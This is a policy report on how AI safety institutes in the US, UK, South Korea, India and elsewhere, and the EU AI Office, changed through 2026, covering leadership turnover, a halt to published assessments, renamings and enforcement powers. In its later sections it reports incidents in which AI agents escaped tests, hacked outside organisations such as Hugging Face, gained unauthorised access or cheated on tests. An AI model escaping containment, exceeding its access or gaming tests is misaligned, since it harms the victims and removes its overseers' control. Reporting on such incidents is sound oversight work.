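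The replacement, Chris Fall, had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then spent almost four years as a vice-president at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. He stayed for about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation to Axios on 20 July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also become the centre's acting director.

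The reasons for Fall's departure are unclear. In one letter, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, first called it a resignation and later an ousting by the White House. Khanna (2026) also cited reports that a permanent successor was still several weeks away. Nobody had filled the post permanently by 8 November, so the head of the centre's parent agency also ran the centre for most of the second half of 2026.

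### Officials stop the public reports

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. About a week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. The story, which the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said that CAISI was still evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

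The story also describes a struggle over who should do the testing. Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted security to count for more. Other officials were angry with Cairncross because they believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House memorandum on national security that month left CAISI out of its section on AI threats. OpenAI sided with CAISI and asked for it to have more resources and responsibilities. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, worried that overzealous testing by anybody would slow the release of new models.

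Secrecy about some results is defensible. Anthropic's Mythos model could carry out cyberattacks, and a detailed account of such abilities might help an attacker. AISI withholds some of its methods too. But a general halt goes further than withholding dangerous details, and the White House also had CAISI take down the 5 May announcement that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to testing. The announcement contained no test results, so removing it can't have protected any findings. The timing may have been the reason, since officials were still working on the order.

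Members of both parties objected. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In the letter, published by Senator Budd's office (2026), he argued for letting the centre publish its research where possible. He said this would help competitiveness because companies that build models and tests would benefit from the work of the government's experts. Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner, complained about the wider system in early August. In *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), Senator Warner's office described the standards for judging a model's risk to national security as opaque.

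Khanna complained in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump's own Action Plan had assigned it that subject. He asked Lutnick to justify, by 1 September, the changes of director, the missing announcement and the blocked reports. The Action Plan's phrase "as appropriate" lets officials keep a result private, but they would still have to explain why publication was appropriate in 2025 but not in 2026.

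The rules for testing were also secret. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents about the voluntary framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. Cairncross's office then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### What the centre went on publishing

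The centre has published at least four things since the June instruction, so the Associated Press's report in November that it "has stopped publishing its research" was too sweeping.

Two were assessments of Chinese models. The centre's page still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, and in July the centre and AISI published preliminary findings on the cyber abilities of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Khanna quoted the Kimi report in his letter about missing information, which complained that the reports no longer covered propaganda.

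The other two appeared in October. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that break their operators' rules, which the centre, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued on 16 October. Scale AI also released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions for measuring whether a model gives dangerous help. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that DualChem came out of the February 2025 partnership, but that Scale published it and described the results.

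Officials therefore seem to have allowed, or later resumed, reports on foreign models and general advice to industry, neither of which is awkward for an American developer. The centre's own reports on the dangers of particular American models are missing, and it had apparently published none for at least a year before Cairncross stepped in. His instruction made this existing gap official and took away the centre's freedom to decide when to fill it.

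### "Super intelligence"

In September 2026 Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence". He then ordered federal agencies to use the new term, or "SI", in official communications and in documents other than statutes, according to ExecutiveGov. By 30 September NIST had retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence*. By 12 October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

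Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but Trump's term covers any AI. When CAISSI offers to test "commercial SI systems", it means the kind of product it was testing in August. Its name is not evidence that anyone has asked it to prepare for machines beyond human control.

Lutnick's renaming came with a decision about the centre's purpose, whereas Trump's followed from a rule about vocabulary across the whole executive branch and left the centre's tasks unchanged. The new name puts "innovation" ahead of "standards" and adds "advancing", but this is very weak evidence about the centre's work.

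Trump's reorganisation of AI policy mattered more. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI and keep America ahead in the field. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The other leaders he named come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. None comes from the Commerce Department, where the government's model testers work.

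### Reporting to the White House

Eight days later The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. Reuters, whose summary of the story CNA carried, could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment.

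A senior Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, which would have been in April, the month Burns arrived and left. If that is right, Cairncross was already helping to manage the centre at Lutnick's invitation when he told it to stop publishing in June, and the October plan extended an existing arrangement.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, gave a similar account. Two former government officials, who asked not to be named, said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The story does not name the office or mention a physical move, so it supports the October report on the direction of the change but not on its details. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, and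 pointed instead to the Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

Critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House might alter or mute findings on anything from cybersecurity to bioweapons to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts could make policy in the public's interest.

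Others thought that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money than the $10 million a year it receives. This seems plausible, because distance from the White House had already hurt the centre. In June it was missing from the national security memorandum, and a new group seemed about to take over its work. Three senior officials with direct access to Kratsios and Cairncross would be harder to overlook.

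The two readings are compatible, since the centre could have more influence inside government and less freedom to speak outside it. The evidence for the loss of freedom is stronger. Cairncross, one of the two men the officials would answer to, reportedly stopped the reports, and his office refused to release the testing documents. The evidence for more influence is a White House official's explanation of the plan and some outsiders' hopes, and there was no sign of more money by November. As for the critics' fears, there is good evidence that officials have limited what the centre says publicly, but none that anyone has changed its findings.

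AISI kept publishing after it moved closer to the head of government, so proximity to power does not by itself stop a testing body from publishing. The outcome depends on what the people in charge want from the testers, and Cairncross and Kratsios may want different things. Cairncross pressed for more emphasis on security. Kratsios told Obernolte's hearing in early 2026 that standards were "the focus that they should have", since good standards would help the technology spread through many industries. If security agencies took over evaluating models and the centre kept the standards, both men would be satisfied, but the centre would lose the work most directly related to catastrophic risk.

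### Which changes count as drift?

In June 2025 Lutnick openly narrowed the centre's mandate, under his own name, and Congress could dispute the change. His omission of loss of control was the most serious loss for catastrophic risk, but the centre has since returned to the subject. It published research on how AI agents cheat in tests, held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and helped to write the October practices on agents that escape their operators' control. This is probably because the Action Plan asked for guidance on incidents, and because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, which gave concrete evidence of the danger. The centre's work on loss of control now goes beyond its remit, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a body drifting away from catastrophic risk.

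Money and staff are harder to judge. The $10 million is small compared with AISI's budget, and the Associated Press mentions departures without giving a number. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, which suggests it was busy, but the count doesn't show how thorough they were or how many concerned weapons rather than general ability. The changes in leadership are better documented and probably did some harm, because a testing body depends on companies trusting the person who asks for their unreleased models.

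The halt in publication fits the definition of drift better than the renamings do. It changed what the centre did for the public, but people learned of it from unnamed sources, and there was no published decision for Cairncross or Lutnick to defend. The halt did not end testing, so the centre may still be warning officials about dangerous models. But Congress, outside researchers and foreign governments have lost most of their means of checking whether it gives such warnings or whether anyone acts on them.

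The centre's biggest change was its loss of independence. It had always answered to the commerce secretary, so White House control over its priorities was not new in principle. But in 2026, officials outside the Commerce Department reportedly decided who could not lead it and which kinds of results it could publish. These controls mattered most, and the White House had them before anyone proposed moving the centre's staff. In late November, NIST's page for the centre still listed Lutnick's six tasks and did not mention Cairncross, Kratsios or a new line of command.

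## Did the other national institutes change too?

The other national institutes mostly have not changed, at least in name. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France, India and Australia have each set up an institute, and there is no evidence that any of the seven has been renamed as the British and American ones were. Australia chose the name "AI Safety Institute" in November 2025, nine months after Peter Kyle dropped it for the British institute. But the international network that links most of these bodies has dropped the word "safety" from its name, and little of what it has published since concerns catastrophic risk.

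| Country | Founding | Host and money | Legal basis | Risks named early on | Change since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | An IT agency under the economy ministry | No law of its own | Harmful output, misinformation, unfairness, privacy, security, dangerous uses | No evidence of any |
| Singapore | May 2024, from a university centre | Nanyang Technological University; S$50 million for the centre in 2022 | Ministerial decision | Weak testing methods, unsafe design, AI-generated content | Same name in July 2026 |
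| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation ministry; C$50 million over five years | Ministerial decision | Dangers of advanced AI in general | Same name in July 2026 |
| South Korea | November 2024 | A state laboratory under the science ministry | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Technical failure, misuse, loss of control | Same name; tasks now in law |
| France | January 2025 | The prime minister's national security secretariat and the economy ministry | Government decision joining existing bodies | National security, unreliable models | Same name in July 2026 |
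| India | January 2025 | Electronics and IT ministry; ₹20 crore for the wider safety programme | Ministerial decision | Bias, deepfakes, privacy | No evidence of any |
| Australia | November 2025 | Industry department; A$29.9 million | Ministerial decision | Emerging risks and harms | Same name in July 2026 |

There is good evidence about the names of five of the seven institutes. In July 2026 UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still called the Singaporean and Canadian institutes AI Safety Institutes, and the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) did the same for Australia's. France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security never had a separate word for safety in its name, because the French *sécurité* can mean either safety or security.

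There is much less evidence about the work itself. No change is visible at the smaller institutes, but they have no record of staff and spending comparable to Britain's, so change can't be ruled out. Most also had less focus on catastrophic risk to begin with. Of the seven, only South Korea's clearly named loss of control as one of its subjects at the start.

### The network drops "safety"

The international network of AI safety institutes began at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), its founding document was the Seoul Statement, whose signatories wanted to "accelerate the advancement of the science of AI safety". Germany and Italy signed the statement but are not members of the network, whose last place went to Kenya. The other members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore,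 South Korea and the United States.

The institutes first met in San Francisco that November. They described themselves in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety, and agreed to work on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries with less expertise. Even then, catastrophic risk was not their central focus. Jackson (2024) reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that the launch came with more than $11 million for research into AI-generated content.

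The joint tests were similar. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on its academic knowledge, its ability in several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it had been given. The main purpose was to find out whether institutes testing the same model would get the same results, which they need to know before they can rely on each other's work. The second compared models' safeguards in ten languages. The third, in 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Of these, only cyberattacks come close to catastrophic risk.

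Members of the institutes' international network discussed a new name in Canada in July 2025, after the British and American changes, but some opposed it and the proposal failed, according to the head of the South Korean institute (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). In December, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The Korean official said this followed British-led calls to abandon the old label (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*). The opponents may have given way partly to keep the Americans involved.

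The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gave the official explanation that the science of testing had to keep pace with the technology and that public trust was vital to adoption. The US centre had a more political aim. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the centre took part to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

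In February 2026 the network's members listed eight points of agreement, such as stating an evaluation's purpose and reporting its uncertainties. They left open whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the tested ability could lead to real harm. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that not every evaluation measures risk. That is true, but a network devoted to safety would have had less reason to leave the question open.

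The first full guidance followed in July. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which takes its author's name from the network's new initials, is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and let software, often another AI model, mark the answers. Its advice is useful. For instance, evaluators should check the automatic marks against human judgement, and should try hard to draw out a model's abilities. But the members left out several kinds of test that matter a great deal for catastrophic risk:

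- **Red-teaming** of a model's safeguards.
- **Human uplift studies**, which measure how much better people do a task with the model than with, say, an internet search. Testers can use them to find out whether a model would help a novice make a weapon.
- **Propensity evaluations**, which estimate how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its users.
- **Agentic evaluations**, which test AI agents on long tasks.

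The members can fairly defend their choice to focus on automated tests. New evaluators will probably start with them, other organisations have published guidance on several of the harder kinds of test, and the network plans to turn to agents next. The members' guidance also mentions assessing the risk that a model will help with cyberattacks. But the choice still shows whom the network now serves. The guidance's example of a business objective is a hiring tool that must either avoid missing good candidates or filter out poor ones, which is unrelated to the risks that led Britain and the United States to set up institutes.

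The members openly changed the network's stated purpose. This is weaker evidence that the work changed, because the early joint tests were also mostly about method, and it doesn't show what each institute does in its own country. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, three outside researchers, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), had urged members to seek agreement on companies' safety frameworks, which are developers' policies for handling dangerous abilities. The network chose to begin with benchmarks instead.

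### South Korea: an institute with a law

The South Korean institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state laboratory. A month later, parliament passed the AI Basic Act, which gave the existing institute a legal footing. The Act took effect in January 2026.

Article 12 allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute and lists its tasks, which include analysing risks, developing test methods and safety techniques, working on standards and cooperating with other countries. It does not require the minister to run the institute, nor does it guarantee a budget, so a hostile minister could underfund it. But he could not replace the whole list of tasks with his own, as Howard Lutnick did in Washington, because only parliament can amend the Act.

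The Act also makes it one of the institute's tasks to support binding duties on developers. Developers of the most powerful systems, which the government defines partly by a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, must assess and reduce the risks and report to the ministry. AISI and the US centre have no comparable duties to support.

South Korea's institute has outlasted a change of governing party. It opened under President Yoon Suk Yeol, and his successor from the rival party, Lee Jae-myung, took office in June 2025 promising to make the country one of the world's three leading AI powers. The institute kept its name and used it to sign a cooperation agreement with its Canadian counterpart in July 2026, as Khan (2026) reported in *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement*. The law may have helped the institute survive, but it can't be the whole explanation,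 because the Canadian and Japanese institutes have no such law and also survived new prime ministers, though not a new governing party.

South Korean officials have also taken up security, but without renaming the institute. That same month, the science ministry and the Korea Internet and Security Agency issued a guide to red-teaming AI for security, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Korea Ministry of Science and ICT and Korea Internet and Security Agency* (2026). One guide is limited evidence, but it suggests that the country may be giving such work to its existing security agency.

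### India: adoption from the start

India's institute was part of an industrial programme from the beginning. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics and IT minister, announced it on 30 January 2025, when he also described subsidised computing power for developers and plans for an Indian foundation model. It belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion). The largest share is for computing, while "safe and trusted AI" received ₹20 crore, about 0.2%.

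Vaishnaw chose a "hub and spoke" arrangement, in which universities and other institutions carry out the research, rather than a central laboratory like AISI. The mission's safety projects have covered bias, privacy, deepfake detection, and ways of making a model forget particular data. In November 2025 the ministry published governance guidelines with "innovation over restraint" among their principles.

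India's institute also emphasises innovation, but it works on almost the opposite subjects from the renamed British and American institutes. Kyle and Lutnick removed bias from their institutes' work and kept weapons and cyberattacks, whereas the Indian projects are largely about bias and other everyday harms. Indian officials treat those harms as obstacles to adoption, because people who expect a system to discriminate against them have good reason not to use it. An emphasis on innovation is therefore a poor guide to which risks an institute will study.

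India's institute can hardly have drifted from catastrophic risk, because that was never its main purpose. India also did not join the network, so its name change in December 2025 did not affect the institute. However, the network's members planned to meet at the Delhi summit two months later.

### The summits

Governments often founded institutes to coincide with an AI summit, and the mood of the summits changed quickly.

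| Summit | Emphasis | Institutes around that time |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Safety; governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Britain, the United States, then Japan |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Singapore; South Korea promised one |
| Paris, February 2025 | "Action", especially investment | France and India, less than two weeks before |
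| Delhi, February 2026 | "Impact", especially development | The network published its points of agreement |

The summits probably influenced new institutes more than existing ones. A government that wanted something to announce in Paris had little reason to copy the Bletchley agenda, and India was co-hosting the Paris summit when it set up its institute. Japan, Singapore and South Korea, which had founded theirs earlier, did not rename them when the summits' focus changed. But Kyle renamed AISI three days after the Paris summit ended. Australia is another exception, since it founded a "safety" institute when the summits had largely moved on to other topics.

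By autumn 2026 many leaders were talking about catastrophe again. Twenty-two of them, including the leaders of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the European Commission, called on 21 September for mandatory testing before release and asked the United Nations to consider a new body to set standards. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, Britain and France were not among them. The leaders of at least five members of the network wanted compulsory testing, but the network's own guidance was still voluntary and covered the simpler tests.

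President Macron then hosted an online meeting on 9 November. The resulting text, reproduced in full in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating models, focused particularly on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Under the declaration, the network may help make test results comparable. Signatories also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. If the American government joined, this would reverse the US centre's recent practice.

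BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that neither the United States nor China had signed the declaration, and that nobody had explained how its commitments would be enforced. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the text lacked enforcement power.

Japan's government is worried about catastrophic risk but has not backed common rules for it. Sanae Takaichi, the prime minister, told the meeting that advanced AI posed new security challenges, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), a Jiji Press report. She also cited the expertise of Japan's institute, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The Dutch list includes Japan among the signatories,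 but Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported that Takaichi did not sign. Her chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, confirmed this and said that Japan did not want to prejudge any approach at this stage, according to elbalad.news' *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The Dutch list also includes Britain, but BetaKit's does not, so it is unclear whether Britain, the network's coordinator, has signed.

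## What can the European AI Office do that the institutes cannot?

The European AI Office can demand answers from a developer, examine its model, and require the company to restrict the model or take it off the European market. A company that refuses risks a fine. AISI and the US centre can do none of these things. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and its powers come from the AI Act of 2024. By early December 2026, it had publicly used only the mildest of these powers, asking questions.

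### How a model comes under the rules

Most of the AI Act deals with particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives as examples easier development of chemical or biological weapons, difficulty controlling autonomous models, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation. The category therefore includes catastrophic risk but is broader.

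Under Article 51, the Commission presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order and in South Korea's rules. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific advisers, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51 Classification of General-Purpose AI Models*. This power matters because better training methods may let a developer reach the same level of ability with less computing.

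Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can dispute the classification, and the Commission decides. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the developer has to show from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk.

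Article 55 then gives the developer four duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including red-teaming
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack

These duties are broad, so independent experts wrote a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to spell them out, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign have to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

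The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in every model with systemic risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. AISI works on all four. The US centre's remit omits loss of control, but every company that has signed the chapter must assess it.

Signatories also have to adopt a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the day of the model's release. They set the level of acceptable risk themselves, but the Office can challenge their judgement.

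### One model, from training to fine

Suppose a developer calculates in March that a training run will pass 10^25 operations, and notifies the Commission within two weeks. It has signed the Code, so it tests the model for the four risks and finds that the model gives novices useful help with growing a dangerous virus. The company adds filters, tests again, decides that the remaining risk is below its limit, sends its report to the AI Office and releases the model in September. It needs no licence, and the AI Office does not have to test the model before release.

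Suppose that in November an agent running on the model breaks into a hospital's computers. The Code gives a signatory five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission can then take the following steps.

| Article | What the Commission can do | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The AI Office asks for the test results and for records of how the company monitored its agents |
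| 92 | Evaluate the model, itself or through independent experts, if the information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risk | Experts get access to the model and repeat the company's tests |
| 93 | Require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The company has to stop offering agents in Europe until it has fixed the flaw |
| 101 | Impose a fine | The company pays for breaking the rules, or for refusing information or access |

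The Office can hold a structured dialogue with a company before requiring any measures, and the Commission can make the company's promises from that dialogue binding. *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a summary by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, describes an implementing regulation that covers how companies must grant access. The regulation also lets companies see the Commission's file and answer its preliminary findings. These safeguards are fair to companies but will slow any case down.

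The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. For one with a turnover of €100 million, it is €15 million, because 3% would be only €3 million.

If the company had agreed, AISI might have examined this model before September and might have found the weakness in time. The AI Office has much stronger powers, but most of them become useful after release.

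### What the Office has done since August 2026

The duties on developers began to apply on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely in the meantime on alerts from its scientific panel. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's 60 experts until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was no panel to raise an alert for the first ten months.

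During that year the Office relied on talks with developers about improving their practices, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. It intends to continue them, and to use its powers where talks are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in their dealings with the Office, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but Article 91 obliges developers of general-purpose models to answer.

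Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about 20 on copyright and training data. Chinese companies were among them, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), testing by outside experts, and monitoring after release.

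The first subject was a set of incidents from the summer, when OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarised a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents, that the Office found them insufficient, and that the Commission was now investigating. "Investigating" was probably too strong for formal requests. Virkkunen said in Lisbon on 9 November that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

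She also revealed that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The scientific panel helped to write the questions, and on 23 November it discussed its first work on weapons, cyber risk, manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

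Virkkunen explained the new questions by saying that the Commission still lacked a full picture, although the companies had reported incidents as the law requires. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. The reporting duty produces information that a voluntary institute might never get, but companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

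The Office has opened a whistleblower tool for people who work with developers and a complaints channel for businesses that build on the developers' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These could expose a company that hides an incident, but are less likely to help when nobody at the company knows about the incident.

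The public has not seen the companies' answers, and members of the panel have signed confidentiality declarations. By early December the Commission had not announced any fines, restrictions or model evaluations under Article 92.

### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke out during testing, some lawyers conclude that the rules do not cover these incidents. A Commission official replied that the Office would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model had escaped and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* called this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first court cases.

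The official's reading fits the Act's purpose better than it fits the Act's wording. The Act does cover "testing in real world conditions", but it defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accident. The lawyers' argument would be weaker if a company had already released the model and was testing it again.

If a court agreed with the lawyers, the Office would have little say over the period when companies run their newest models under the least outside scrutiny. An institute with a voluntary agreement might then see more of a dangerous model than the Office could.

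### Forty safety staff and a growth agenda

The Office also needs people who can examine a model. Before its powers took effect, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that it employed more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, most of these had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. AISI has far more technical staff and does not have to police companies.

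The Office can call on its scientific panel, whose members include Yoshua Bengio, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser. It has also sought contractors to help with AI safety, including the evaluation of agents. In September 2026 the Commission was still building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Office therefore seems to have gained the power to evaluate models while it still lacked much of the equipment to do so.

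Earlier in 2026 the EU's access to advanced models depended on developers' goodwill, as Britain's still does. When Anthropic's Mythos model caused alarm about hacking, the company offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access. Virkkunen told the same member of parliament that access would be mandatory where necessary from August.

The Office must also promote AI, and one of its units deals with innovation. In October 2025 Virkkunen launched a Frontier AI initiative with EU-wide competitions to develop advanced models (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*). A winning model might well exceed 10^25 operations, and the Office would then have to regulate a model that the Commission had helped to create. After the first information requests, Virkkunen told reporters that the most important thing was to develop European models faster, so that Europe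 would not depend on American and Chinese ones. The new scientific adviser is to support innovation and adoption as well as testing.

Andy Burnham created the same mixture of jobs when he moved AISI to the Cabinet Office. But Virkkunen has less freedom than British ministers. She can decide how many people work on loss of control and how hard they press the companies, but she can't remove the developers' duties, because the European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the law that sets them.

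The same staff must also spend time on other work. Most of the first requests concerned copyright. Since 2 December the Office has also shared responsibility for enforcing a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### Lobbying, the Omnibus and the companies that did not sign

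In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause to the Act that would have covered its rules for general-purpose models. The next month President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. Virkkunen opposed a delay in September, as MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* reported, but the Commission proposed one two months later.

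The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), rules for "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement, now apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts apply from August 2028. Lawmakers attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

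EU lawmakers did not postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission's power to fine those developers began on schedule, six days after the Omnibus took effect. Lawmakers delayed protection against discrimination by hiring or lending software but kept the rules on weapons and loss of control. Peter Kyle made a similar choice for AISI but went further, since the EU only delayed that protection. The EU's choice doesn't show that European politicians care more about catastrophe, because the systemic-risk rules were probably easier to keep. They fall on a few developers, most of them foreign, while the delayed high-risk rules would burden thousands of European businesses.

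There is little sign that American pressure has stopped enforcement. The Office sent its most pointed questions to two American companies, although the US centre's remit includes resisting foreign regulation of American technology. The pressure may have affected the pace of enforcement, but there is no direct evidence of that. The EU has also been seeking a global agreement on AI. According to Uuk's summary, the Financial Times reported that Brussels had failed to win Trump over but hoped for more from the new Congress, after Democrats won both chambers in November.

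Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the Commission. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no Chinese developer was on the list of signatories the Commission published that August.

A company that stays out still has duties under Article 55, so Meta avoids much less by refusing than it would by refusing a voluntary agreement with AISI. Its refusal does make the Office's job harder, because Meta has made no detailed commitments for officials to check. In October Virkkunen named Meta, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, when she listed incidents in which developers had lost control of agents.

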